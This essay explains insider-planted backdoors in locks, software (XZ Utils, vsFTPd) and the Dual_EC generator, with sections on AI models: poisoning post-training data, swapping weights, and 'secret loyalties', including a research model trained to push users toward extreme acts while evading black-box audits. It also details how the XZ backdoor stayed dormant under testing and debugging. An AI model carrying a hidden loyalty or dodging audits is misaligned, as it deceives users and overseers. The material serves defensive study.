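# Insider-Planted Backdoors in Software and Hardware, and What They Teach About AI Models

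## What a planted backdoor is and who can plant one

A backdoor is a deliberately hidden function in a product that gives someone access or influence without the users' knowledge. Investigators have found backdoors in file servers, home routers and office safes, and cryptographers have long suspected one in a US government standard for random numbers. Often the person who hid the function was authorized to work on the product. Such a person is a trusted contributor, which means anyone whose role lets their changes into a product, such as an employee, a volunteer who maintains a free program, the author of a technical standard or a supplier of parts. Passwords and firewalls do little to stop trusted contributors, because changing the product is their job.

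AI safety researchers now study the same problem, asking whether someone could train an AI model to serve a hidden party and whether anyone else would notice. Software and chip engineering offer decades of cases and defences to learn from, though a trained model differs from a written program in ways that limit the comparison.

### Backdoor, trigger and payload

An electronic lock on an office safe opens to the owner's code. Many such locks also open to a second code, which the manufacturer set and only the manufacturer knows. This is common industry practice, according to a press release from the office of US Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Urges NCSC to Warn Public About Backdoor Codes to Commercial Locks* (2024). The second code is the trigger, the input or condition that switches on a hidden function. The payload is what that function does, which here is to unlock the safe. An owner could use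 the lock every day for ten years and never learn of the second code, because the lock otherwise works as advertised.

The US Department of Defense bars these codes from locks that guard government secrets. It also confirmed to Wyden's office that the government had kept quiet about the codes to avoid revealing how it gets into safes itself. People other than the builders sometimes learn to use a hidden entrance. In *Hacking Electronic Safes*, Schneier quotes one of two researchers who, judging by their tests, turned an unlocking method meant for locksmiths into a way to open almost any lock in one product line.

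Software backdoors can be just as simple. The official release of vsFTPd, a program that serves files over a network, once contained a backdoor. Anyone who typed ":)" as the username got a command line with full control of the machine (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026, *Not In My Git Yard*). A trigger can also be something nobody has to type, such as a date on the system clock.

*Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) draws a fairly precise distinction between a backdoor and an ordinary bug that lets an attacker in. It describes a system as a set of states with transitions between them, and compares three versions of that system: the one the developer intended, the one that actually exists in the product, and the one the user expects. A backdoor is present in the developer's version and the actual product, but not in the user's version. An accidental vulnerability is present only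 in the actual product, because neither the developer nor the user had it in mind.

An outsider can examine only the product itself, which is sometimes enough to show intent. If the code compares the password with a fixed secret word and lets the visitor in on a match, nobody wrote that by mistake. Other flaws are ambiguous. If the code copies the visitor's text into a fixed-length stretch of memory without checking the text's length, overlong text spills into neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can use the spill to take control of the program. Programmers often make this error by accident, but someone could also make it on purpose, and the code would look the same. Thomas and Francillon call the deliberate version a deniable backdoor and conclude that no purely technical test can distinguish it from an accident. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as a change log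 showing who introduced the flaw and whether they had any legitimate reason to touch that code.

GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, uses the word "bugdoor" for the same thing in its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021). Its analysts found that 17% of a random sample of 521 security advisories concerned explicitly malicious behaviour. They would have counted a successful bugdoor in the other 83%, as a mistake. The eleven real-world backdoors that Thomas and Francillon dissect are also all explicit rather than deniable. The backdoors that people recognise are the crude ones, so the record probably makes planters look clumsier than they are.

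*ROSA* (2025), which presents a tool for finding backdoors, uses the word for unintentional ones too, such as a debugging login that a developer forgot to remove. With insiders, the concern is deliberate backdoors, because a person who means to hide something will also try to defeat the usual checks.

### How software, chips and AI models get made

A supply chain is all the people, parts, tools and steps involved in making a product and delivering it to its user. Software, chips and AI models each have their own, and a trusted contributor can plant a backdoor at many points in each.

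Software begins as source code, text that people can read. Programmers keep it in a repository that logs every change, and a proposed change usually has to pass automated tests and, in careful projects, a second person's review. A build system then translates the source into machine instructions and combines them with dependencies, components written by other people. Someone then publishes the package for users to install. SLSA, an industry specification for supply chain security, lists known attacks at nearly every step. A contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added a change that redirected funds to their own account. At the software company SolarWinds, attackers tampered with the build platform so that it inserted malicious code during each build, which no one reading the source would have seen. People other than the author of a change can therefore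 introduce a backdoor or let one through. A reviewer can approve bad code, an administrator can briefly switch off the review rule, and whoever assembles the release can package something other than the published source. The maintainer of a dependency can reach every product that includes it, which is how the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library, threatened the remote-login program OpenSSH.

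A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture. A chip starts as a specification and a choice of ready-made circuit blocks, often from other firms. Design software converts a high-level description of the chip into a more detailed one, and then into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. After the conversions, engineers check that the new version still behaves like the old one. They also add test circuitry for probing the finished chip and arrange everything into a physical layout. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, describe how each of these steps can go wrong. A purchased block can arrive with a backdoor inside, a corrupted conversion tool can add hidden logic, a corrupted checking tool can fail to report it, and the test circuitry can conceal an extra access port. By combining categories, Hashmat and colleagues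 count 717 possible attacks through the design software alone. They rate 60 as highly feasible and built three. Most design companies have no advanced factory of their own, so they then send the layout to an outside one, called a foundry. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) notes that an insider can alter the layout files or the masks, the stencils that print each layer, and that a rogue process engineer at the foundry can replace individual cells.

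Developers train an AI model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. They collect and clean an enormous amount of data, much of it from the internet. Pre-training then adjusts the model weights, billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves, until the model predicts that data well. Post-training on smaller and more carefully chosen data, such as example answers and human ratings, turns the result into a usable assistant, and updates continue after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that different developers sometimes handle different stages. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) regard training data as the main route for planting a backdoor. An outsider can leave poisoned text on public websites and hope that it survives the filters. Post-training data is mostly private, so tampering with it generally takes inside access, but an insider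 can read the filtering code and write data that passes. Banerjee and Aarne also think that companies probably vet this data less strictly because they expect attackers to be outsiders. An insider could also leave the data alone and swap the finished weights for a set trained elsewhere.

### Five kinds of planter

Who the planter is matters a good deal, because a defence that stops one kind can be useless against another.

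An infiltrator starts as a stranger and does honest work until a project gives them responsibility. Open-source projects are exposed to this because they depend on contributions from strangers. The best-known example is the XZ Utils backdoor, planted under the name "Jia Tan". An infiltrator can also run several accounts, proposing a change from one and approving it from another, as SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes.

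An employee acting alone already has the access needed to plant a backdoor. The SushiSwap contractor is one example, and a rogue engineer at a foundry would be another. For AI companies, Banerjee and Aarne list foreign recruitment, ideology and personal grievance as likely motives, and they rate such an attack as moderately likely because the prospect of prosecution deters some people. The standard safeguard is to require a second person's approval for every change. This works well against someone acting alone, but SLSA's working draft states that its controls do not currently address two colluding colleagues, a reviewer who approves without reading, or a bugdoor that fools an honest reviewer.

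A designer with authority over a standard can plant a backdoor by publishing a specification with a weakness in it. Manufacturers who follow the specification then build the weakness into their products in good faith, and a reviewer who compares a product with the specification will find that they match. Dual_EC, a random-number generator that the US National Security Agency put forward for standardisation, is suspected of being a backdoor of this kind.

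A company can also plant a backdoor itself, on orders from its leadership or from a state. Requiring a second employee's approval then offers very little protection, because both employees work for the planter. SLSA states that its controls cannot directly mitigate a malicious producer, so customers must rely on the firm's reputation, its legal exposure and, for open-source products, other people reading the code. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a precedent for executive-level abuse. A company may also be forced to cooperate. In his letter about safe locks, Wyden argued that Chinese law could make the manufacturer SECURAM secretly hand over its codes. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names company leaders and states as the most worrying planters for AI. Senior people at an AI developer can reach the training systems and bypass the monitoring, and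 the essay predicts that several states will get covert insiders into the leading companies.

Finally, an intruder can steal an insider's access. In 2021 attackers breached the server that held the source code of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, and added a backdoor. It entered the code by the same route as legitimate changes. *2020 State of the Octoverse* describes account hijacking as the usual way for an attacker to get permission to change a package's code.

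Two famous cases show what a person can do with an insider's access, however that person got it. They are weaker evidence about disloyal employees, because neither is simply a case of an employee turning against an employer. "Jia Tan" was an outsider who became an insider. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, built Dual_EC into its firewalls, and someone altered the firewalls' version of it in 2012. Juniper attributes that change to intruders, so a single backdoor can involve a standards designer, a company's own engineering choice and a break-in.

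### Secret loyalty

Besides a hidden password, an AI model could contain a secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately trained into the model, to advance a particular party's interests. This party, called the principal, could be a government, a company or a single executive. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) distinguishes secret loyalties from open ones, such as a published instruction to favour the developer, which customers and regulators can at least argue about.

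Secret loyalties vary in activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the model acts on its loyalty. A narrowly activated model acts only when it meets a particular password or situation, while a broadly activated one looks for opportunities in every conversation. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do. It ranges from carrying out one prepared act, such as inserting a specific flaw into code, to working out independently what would help the principal. A loyalty can be narrow in one dimension and broad in the other. For example, a password might activate a model that then uses its own judgement.

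A conventional backdoor has a narrow trigger and a narrow behaviour. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the attacker fixes both during training, whereas an attacker who plants a broad secret loyalty supplies only a goal and leaves the model to determine when and how to act on it.

Software backdoors can be flexible too. The vsFTPd backdoor gave its user a command line, through which a person can do nearly anything, but a human attacker had to connect and type the commands. A broadly loyal model would not need a person to direct it. The first models that researchers built to study narrow secret loyalties are much closer to conventional backdoors. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained theirs to push users towards extreme acts in favour of one politician under narrow conditions, and to behave as ordinary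 assistants the rest of the time.

In AI models, as in older systems, it can also be hard to tell a backdoor from a bug. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a publicly deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Nobody could tell from the answers alone whether someone had intended this.

### Four questions for every case

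The same four questions apply to a backdoor in a safe lock, a firewall or a language model: how the planter gained access, where they hid the backdoor, what triggered it, and how someone found it.

Attackers planted the vsFTPd backdoor by breaking into the server that distributed the program. They hid it in the release package, outside the repository where developers would have seen the change. A smiley face in the username field triggered it. Kokkonis and colleagues credit a mixture of manual inspection and chance for the discovery of this backdoor and those in the other open-source incidents they review. These incidents include only backdoors that someone found, and no one knows how many others there are.

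## The XZ Utils backdoor, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that Linux systems use to unpack newly installed software and often the kernel, the core of the operating system. Nearly 30,000 packages in the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). The Finnish programmer Lasse Collin designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, then maintained the tools largely alone and without pay.

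In February 2024 the second maintainer of XZ Utils, who went by the name Jia Tan, released a version with a backdoor. It would have let the holder of one secret key run commands on any affected server that accepted remote logins. By then Jia Tan had worked on the project for more than two years, mostly doing things it needed. Much of that work was done in a public repository and mailing list, so outsiders can follow the infiltration almost day by day.

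### From stranger to maintainer

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructed the social side of the attack within days of its discovery. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) later examined it more systematically, using 1,020 commits (individual changes recorded in a repository), 307 mailing-list messages and 2,944 GitHub events. Both start on 29 October 2021, when Jia Tan sent the mailing list a harmless patch that added a small settings file for text editors. The patches that followed were also harmless.

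In April 2022 a newcomer called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow. On 7 June Kumar wrote that "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin replied the next day that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, then suggested that Collin hand one of the two versions to somebody else. By 29 June Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

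The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. Cox concludes that they were probably fakes, invented to push Collin into sharing control, and that this worked. They probably were fakes, but their effect is less clear, because Collin had already told the list on 19 May that Jia Tan was helping him privately and might take on a bigger role, and most of the pressure came after that. The emails may only have hurried a decision he was already making. Przymus and Durieux, who had no access to the private conversations, counted eight new people on the list during this period, six of whom were never active again. They found no direct link between these accounts and Jia Tan.

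Control then passed to Jia Tan in stages. From 30 November 2022, bug reports went to an address that Collin and Jia Tan shared. On 30 December, by Cox's dating, Jia Tan added a batch of changes directly to the repository, which shows that Jia Tan had commit access, the right to change the code without asking. In March 2023, Jia Tan became the contact for OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that feeds programs large amounts of malformed input and reports crashes to their maintainers. In January 2024, the project's web page moved to GitHub, where Jia Tan could edit it. Collin kept sole control of his original website and its copy of the code, according to his statement on the incident, Tukaani's *xz backdoor*.

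The two chronologies disagree about several steps.

| Event | Cox | Przymus and Durieux |
|---|---|---|
| Collin accepts a first commit by Jia Tan | 7 February 2022 | 22 February 2022 |
| Jia Tan gets a place in the project's GitHub organisation | Joins it, 28 October 2022 | Creates it, 12 December 2022 |
| Jia Tan makes a first release | 18 March 2023 | 13 December 2022 |
| First commit that serves the backdoor | 23 February 2024 | 22 January 2024 |
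| Jia Tan disables a security feature called Landlock | 28 February 2024 | 26 February 2024 |

Collin later reviewed each of Jia Tan's commits and published notes on Tukaani, the project's home site, that help with two of these rows. He places the first preparation for the backdoor in January 2024, which supports the earlier date. He also writes that he built the release files for the March 2023 version himself, although Jia Tan had signed that version's tag in the repository. If so, Jia Tan took over building the release files later than either chronology suggests, and the attack eventually happened in those files.

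Very little of Jia Tan's work was malicious. Przymus and Durieux found eight malicious commits, all from 2024, and Collin also counts eight. Przymus and Durieux classified every line that Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translations than program code. Such work keeps an account visibly busy and attracts little scrutiny. Much of it was fairly mechanical, such as running a spelling checker or clearing compiler warnings. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make it even easier to build a reputation this way. They say the campaign lasted 2.6 years, but the dates they give, 29 October 2021 to 28 March 2024, are about 2.4 years apart.

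Collin's notes on the rest of the commits read like an ordinary code review. Most entries are just "OK". Some of Jia Tan's code had bugs or was more complicated than necessary, and Collin tidied it up. A few times he accepted changes he found useless because Jia Tan kept insisting. Jia Tan also fixed real faults, including a very old one in the Windows version.

### How the backdoor reached the login server

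The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the remote-login program on most Linux servers. XZ Utils has no obvious connection to OpenSSH, and the attack took several steps to get from one to the other.

Jia Tan began by hiding the malicious code in two test files. Developers test a compression library on sample files, including deliberately damaged ones, and people can't read these files the way they read source code. According to notes that had been in the project for years, many of the samples were made by hand in a byte editor, so no better source existed for them. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added a few more samples, including the two with the malicious code, one labelled as a corrupt file and the other as a large, valid one.

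These files did nothing while they sat in the repository. The instructions for unpacking them were in a build script that Jia Tan put only into the release archive, the source code file that Linux distributions download and compile. GitHub generates a release archive automatically from the repository, but many older projects also upload one made by hand, with extra files that make building easier. The script, build-to-host.m4, is a standard file that normally appears in handmade archives, so its presence looked unremarkable, but Jia Tan had altered its contents. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, looked at about 61 important Debian packages and found that only 10 relied directly on the automatic archives. They also point out that a reproducible build would not have helped, since repeating the build from a poisoned archive would have produced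 the same poisoned result.

Someone could have caught the altered script by comparing it with the standard version. Collin had done something similar for an earlier release, 5.4.5. After noticing odd file permissions in Jia Tan's archive, he compared it with a copy he built himself and found nothing else wrong. According to Tukaani's notes, Jia Tan would not admit to what looked like a simple mistake, even though admitting it would have ended the questions.

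When a distribution compiled version 5.6.0, the altered script repaired the "corrupt" file by swapping certain characters, then unpacked a second script from it. The second script removed stretches of junk data from the large file's contents and reassembled the rest. Securelist's *XZ backdoor story*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, traces the chain to a third script, which decrypted precompiled code and added it to liblzma, the core library of XZ Utils. The third script also deleted one underscore from the name of a function that liblzma calls. The new name matched the attacker's function, so liblzma called that function instead.

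This call happened very early because of a feature called ifunc, which lets a library contain several versions of a function and pick the fastest one for the processor. The code that makes this choice runs while the program is starting, shortly before the system locks the program's table of function addresses against changes. An account named Hans Jansen had contributed ifunc support to XZ Utils in June 2023, citing a small gain in speed. The account returned in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored release, and Cox found no other trace of its owner. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the original contribution was genuine.

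OpenSSH does not use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify OpenSSH so that it can notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. The modified version loaded systemd's library, which loaded liblzma. Distributions that do not make this change, such as Arch Linux, were not exposed in this way.

Once loaded into the login server, the attacker's code waited for the system to look up the address of RSA_public_decrypt, a function the server uses to check a visitor's cryptographic key. It then replaced that address with the address of its own function, so the attacker's code ran first whenever a visitor offered such a key. For ordinary visitors, it called the real function, and their logins succeeded or failed as usual.

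Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, a later instalment of Kaspersky's analysis, found that the attacker hid encrypted, digitally signed commands inside the large number that makes up part of an RSA key. The code accepted a command only if the signature came from the attacker's private key. The signature also had to cover a fingerprint of the particular server, so nobody could record a command sent to one machine and replay it on another. A valid command could let the attacker log in with any password or run any instruction with full administrator rights. The code could also suppress log entries, and it rewrote records of successful logins as failed ones.

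The signed key was therefore the trigger, and the payload was whatever the attacker chose to run. Unlike the older vsFTPd backdoor, which anyone who knew about the smiley face could use, this one required the attacker's private key. Without it, even an expert who understood every line of the code could not use the backdoor, and a tester could not have triggered it with any number of trial logins.

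### What kept it dormant

Andres Freund, who discovered the backdoor, worked out most of the conditions under which it stayed inactive and listed them in his public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Some applied when someone compiled XZ Utils, and others each time a program loaded the library. Kaspersky found the last condition in the table.

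| When | Condition for the backdoor to work | Who saw nothing as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | A 64-bit Intel-type Linux machine with the GNU compiler and linker | People building for other systems |
| Compiling | A Debian or RPM package build | Developers compiling a copy for themselves |
| Running | The program is the SSH server, at its usual location | Users of every other program that loads liblzma |
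| Running | The TERM setting is absent and LANG is present | Engineers starting the server by hand from a terminal |
| Running | Two settings for tracing and profiling libraries are absent | Engineers studying how the server loads |
| Running | No debugger detected (rr, and sometimes gdb) | Engineers stepping through the code |
| Running | A particular nonsense setting is absent | Anyone who knew this "kill switch" |

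A terminal normally sets TERM, but a service that systemd starts in the background doesn't have it, so the fourth condition distinguishes a server in normal use from one that somebody is testing from a terminal. When Freund first started the server by hand, the slowness he was trying to explain disappeared. He also suspected that the package-build condition was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

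In July 2023 Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, to switch off ifunc when testing XZ Utils, citing a real incompatibility with one of the testing tools. According to Lins and colleagues, an automatic program labelled the request ready to merge because it came from a registered maintainer of the project, and a person then quickly approved it. Bachmeyer (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, tentatively suggested that the attacker used ifunc in order to have a respectable excuse for testing a different version from the one people would run. He thought a more ordinary mechanism could probably have started the code, but he had not yet checked that it would work.

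### Half a second

Version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February 2024. Debian added it to its development branch on 26 February, and Jia Tan began writing to the Fedora package's maintainer the next day.

On 4 March, Valgrind, a tool that watches a running program for improper use of memory, began reporting errors on Red Hat's systems. The errors pointed to the function through which the backdoor entered. Freund later traced them to a wrong assumption in the attacker's code about the layout of a program's working memory. The people who saw the warnings took them up with the library's maintainers. On 8 March Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox regards as a decoy. Jia Tan made the real repair on 9 March by replacing the two test files, saying that the originals had come from random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1, with the improved backdoor, came out the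 same day.

Freund works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft. Over several weeks he had noticed Valgrind errors and SSH logins using a surprising amount of processor time on machines running Debian's development branch. He timed a login attempt under a username that didn't exist, which failed after 0.299 seconds with the old library and 0.807 seconds with the new one. On his older computer, printing the server's help text took about half a second when the backdoor was active and about a hundredth of a second when it was not.

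The delay occurred because the backdoor found its targets by searching tables of function names in memory, a slow process that it repeated every time the server process started. Freund recorded the processor's path through the program with the backdoor active and inactive, looked for where the two paths diverged, and examined that section in a debugger. He traced the difference to liblzma, which should not have been running during a login. He first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's package and alerted Debian's security team. Then he found the altered script in the project's own release archive.

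He notified the distributions privately on 28 March, and Debian withdrew the new version that day. He published his findings on 29 March. By then the backdoored library had reached the development branches of Debian and Fedora, the test version of Fedora 40, and openSUSE, but hardly any stable releases.

### How much of this was luck

*Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book about the case, credits the discovery to luck and hard-won instinct. Przymus and Durieux also call it lucky, and they seem right. If the search through memory had been faster, Freund would have had no slow login to investigate. He has said he isn't a security researcher, and he was not looking for a backdoor.

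Luck explains only why Freund noticed the slow login. He could trace it to a culprit because he could read the library's source, compare the release archive with the repository, and see which account had committed the test files and then the "fixes". Others joined in at once. On the day of the announcement, Florian Weimer had already isolated the malicious code and Vegard Nossum had written a script to detect it. A customer who notices that a closed product has become slow can generally only report it to the vendor, and the person who planted the backdoor may be the one who answers, as in the Valgrind episode.

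Openness did much less to prevent the attack. The altered script sat in a public download for almost five weeks, and apparently nobody compared it with the original. Lins and colleagues consider open source a major advantage for analysing an attack quickly once someone has found it. That is a narrower claim than saying that many readers will catch a backdoor. They also think the security community should assume that comparable attacks are already under way elsewhere, including in closed products, but they have no evidence of any.

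The attacker may also have been in a hurry. On 29 February 2024 a developer proposed that systemd's library should stop loading liblzma automatically, as part of a general effort to slim the library down. This would apparently have cut the path from XZ Utils to the login server. The developers accepted the change on 5 March. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher whom Cox cites, speculated that the attacker knew about it and sped up as a result. That fits the frantic repairs of early March better than it fits the first poisoned release, version 5.6.0, which came out five days before the proposal, although systemd's developers had mentioned the idea twice in late January. Przymus and Durieux suggest that the attacker was aiming for the versions of Red Hat and Debian due that spring, and both explanations could be true. With more time, the attacker might have fixed the slow search and the memory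 errors before releasing anything.

### Would anyone have recognised Jia Tan?

*Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) examines whether an infiltrator's activity looks different from an honest contributor's. Nealon collected public records from XZ Utils and a group of comparable projects, all connected with systemd, and searched the records for two patterns.

The first was a newcomer who soon began approving their own changes. Of 1,996 people who had proposed changes, 40 had approved at least one of their own without review. After she removed long-standing contributors, four remained. One was Jia Tan, who first approved their own change ten months after their first commit. The other three were legitimate. One of them started after only two months and did it 43 times, compared with Jia Tan's 24. This person had become the main maintainer of another library after meeting the previous maintainer in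 person.

The second pattern was a contributor doing a large share of the work in a short time. Jia Tan had written 17.4% of all commits to XZ Utils but was present for 12.5% of the project's history. As before, the search produced four names, and the three besides Jia Tan were innocent.

A list of four is short enough for a person to check, so Nealon considers both searches useful as early warnings. They may well be, but she designed them after reading accounts of what Jia Tan did and tested them on data that included Jia Tan, so they were almost certain to flag that account. Finding out whether they would catch a different infiltrator would take a second case, and the next attacker could read the paper and avoid the behavior it looks for. Przymus and Durieux acknowledge the same difficulty. They studied a single, sophisticated attack knowing how it ended, and hindsight can make a helpful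 volunteer's enthusiasm look sinister. They doubt that Collin could have distinguished an attacker from a helpful volunteer at the time.

The case shows that a patient stranger can gain full control of a component that a large part of the internet depends on, but not how often this happens.

### Clean-up and leftovers

GitHub suspended the accounts of both Jia Tan and Collin, and restored Collin's on 2 April 2024. Debian stopped building packages and rebuilt its build machines in case the code had spread to them. Collin checked years of Jia Tan's work and published clean releases on 29 May. He found nothing malicious in the earlier release archives that Jia Tan had made. He removed ifunc support and left the malicious test files in the repository's history, where they are harmless without the script that unpacked them.

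In late February Jia Tan had also sabotaged a file of build settings by adding a stray full stop, which made the build treat the computer as not supporting Landlock, a Linux feature for restricting what a program may do. This would have removed a layer of protection from the xz command, which people use to compress files by hand. The change had no bearing on the attack on OpenSSH, and Cox could not say what it was meant to prepare for.

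The project is healthier than it was before the backdoor was discovered. Przymus and Durieux counted 19 active developers in the last months before the discovery and 322 people who interacted with the project afterwards. A long-standing contributor became its second maintainer. OpenSSH's developers began looking for ways to make the distributions' modifications to their software unnecessary.

Some copies of the backdoor are still around. Many companies run software in containers, which start from a ready-made image of a small Linux system. In August 2025 the security firm Binarly reported that twelve official Debian images on Docker Hub, the main public store of such images, still contained the poisoned library. *Persistent Risk* (2025) also describes images that other people had built on top of these twelve, bringing the total to more than 35. The true number is probably higher, because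 Binarly searched only a small part of the store and only Debian images. Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the images, but they declined, arguing that people should use current ones. The practical danger is small, as Binarly concedes, because an attacker would need the private key and network access to a container running an SSH server, and most containers don't run one.

### Who was behind it

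As of July 2026, more than two years later, nobody had publicly identified Jia Tan (FOSS Force, 2026). In a book published that month, Mastronardi argues that the person may never be identified.

Early attempts to identify Jia Tan relied on the timestamps in the repository. Jia Tan's commits usually carried the time zone of China and Singapore, eight hours ahead of UTC, but a few carried one used in Eastern Europe and Israel. Some people thought these were slips that revealed the attacker's real location. Collin has more ordinary explanations. Jia Tan sometimes recorded a commit under Collin's name by agreement, and some routine operations in Git, the software that manages the repository, rewrite dates. One of the commits that had raised suspicion was work the two had shared.

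Bachmeyer ignored the stated time zones, which anyone can change with a single setting, and looked at the commit times in UTC. About 85% of the commits fell between 12:00 and 17:00, or 91% without the hectic months of 2024. In the time zone that Jia Tan claimed, those hours run from eight in the evening until one in the morning. The activity also stopped rather abruptly at 17:00 UTC, which looked to Bachmeyer like the end of an office day somewhere further west. He called the pattern a weak indicator and asked others to check it. Alejandro Colomar, who was working on the same question, used Bachmeyer's script the next day and found a mistake in his own analysis.

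The suspicion that a state was responsible rests mostly on the patience and skill the attack required. Lins and colleagues speculated about a sophisticated organisation with stable funding, and Bachmeyer imagined a government office, but neither had evidence pointing to a particular country. One determined person with a private income could perhaps have done it, although the use of several accounts and the range of expertise make a group seem more likely.

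The attacker's purpose is just as unclear. Researchers have found no sign that anyone used the backdoor before Freund exposed it. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) notes that nobody has seen the code the attacker intended to run on the servers, and that it could have been anything from a program for stealing encryption keys to ordinary malware.

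## The Dual_EC random-number generator and the Juniper firewalls

The suspected backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC) is a single constant, whereas Jia Tan had to hide a whole program in XZ Utils. The constant was part of a published US government standard for years. The National Security Agency (NSA), which supplied it, protects the US government's communications and intercepts other people's. From 2008, Juniper's firewalls used a different constant, which intruders replaced with another in 2012.

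### Why predictable random numbers break encryption

Encryption methods are normally public so that experts can check them. As Kostyuk and Landau (2022) explain in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, users rely on the secrecy of a key, a long number that nobody else should be able to guess. Computers make keys from random numbers, but they need far more of these than physical processes can supply quickly. They therefore use a pseudorandom number generator, which stretches a small amount of physical randomness into many numbers. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state. For each request, it calculates an output from the state, then replaces the state with a new one. These steps add no randomness, so anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output.

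When two machines open an encrypted connection, each usually sends the other an unencrypted nonce, a random number meant to be used once. The generator that produced the nonce may produce a secret key moments later. A sound generator makes it infeasible to work out its internal state from the nonce. An eavesdropper who can work out the state can calculate the key and decrypt the connection without attacking the encryption method itself.

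### The arithmetic of Dual_EC

Dual_EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points (pairs of numbers that satisfy a particular equation) with a rule for adding one point to another. Multiplying a point Q by a number s means adding s copies of Q. A computer can do this quickly even when s is enormous. Finding s from Q and s·Q is called the discrete logarithm problem, and no publicly known method can solve it in a reasonable time on a well-chosen curve.

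The standard fixes two points, P and Q. If the current state is s1, the generator outputs x(s1·Q) and its next state is x(s1·P), where x(·) is the first coordinate of a point. An outsider who sees the output can't work back to s1, so the output appears to reveal nothing.

However, P is a multiple of Q, so P = d·Q for some number d. Someone who knows d can recover the point s1·Q from the output and multiply it by d. The result, d·s1·Q, equals s1·P, whose first coordinate is the generator's next state.

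The same trick works with small numbers if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Multiplying a point by s then becomes raising a number to the power s. Let Q = 5 and d = 6. Then P is 8, the remainder of 5⁶ = 15,625. Suppose the state s1 is 3.

| | Inside the generator | Someone outside who knows d = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 5³ = 125, remainder 10 | Sees 10 |
| Next state | 8³ = 512, remainder 6 | 10⁶ = 1,000,000, remainder 6 |
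| Next output | 5⁶ = 15,625, remainder 8 | Does the same sum and predicts 8 |

Both calculations give 6 because (5³)⁶ and (5⁶)³ are the same number. In this toy version, anyone could find d by trying powers of 5 until one gave 8. The real curve, P-256, has roughly 2²⁵⁶ points, far too many to try.

The real generator outputs only 30 of each coordinate's 32 bytes, so the attacker has to try all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possibilities for the two missing bytes. Only about half of these give the coordinate of a point on the curve. The attacker multiplies each of those points by d, calculates what the generator would output next, and compares this with the next bytes of real output. Shumow and Ferguson tested this at Microsoft with a Q they had made themselves, as they reported in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* in 2007. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

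Only someone who knows d can use the backdoor, just as only someone with a secret key could use the one in XZ Utils. But the XZ attacker would have had to send data to a server, while an eavesdropper who knows d only has to record Dual_EC traffic. The machine behaves the same for everyone, so there is no trigger for a tester to find.

### How it became a standard

John Kelsey, a cryptographer at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) who worked on the standard, recounts in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the project began around 1998 in a banking standards group and made very little progress. It gradually became an effort by NIST and NSA staff, with some help from Canada's signals intelligence agency. The banking group belonged to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), where membership is expensive and few universities take part. Kostyuk and Landau think NSA chose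 to begin there to keep academic cryptographers away. Kelsey lists the lack of academic feedback among the reasons for moving the work to NIST, but by then Dual_EC was already in the draft.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had its own draft, which did not include Dual_EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved it. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, found that the United States was the only country to object to the entire document and that it attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC, with P and Q already filled in. ISO published a standard containing Dual_EC in 2005.

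In October 2004 Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, who had presented Dual_EC at a NIST workshop that summer, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. Anyone who kept that private key could calculate d. Johnson added that the designers could have generated Q by an open method, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Ten years later, Kelsey wrote that he hadn't understood at the time why this was significant.

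The designers could have shown that they didn't know d by using an open method to generate a point. For example, they could have put a published phrase through a hash function, which scrambles its input irreversibly, and turned the result into a point. Trying thousands of phrases wouldn't have helped them learn d, because each one would have left them with a new discrete logarithm to solve.

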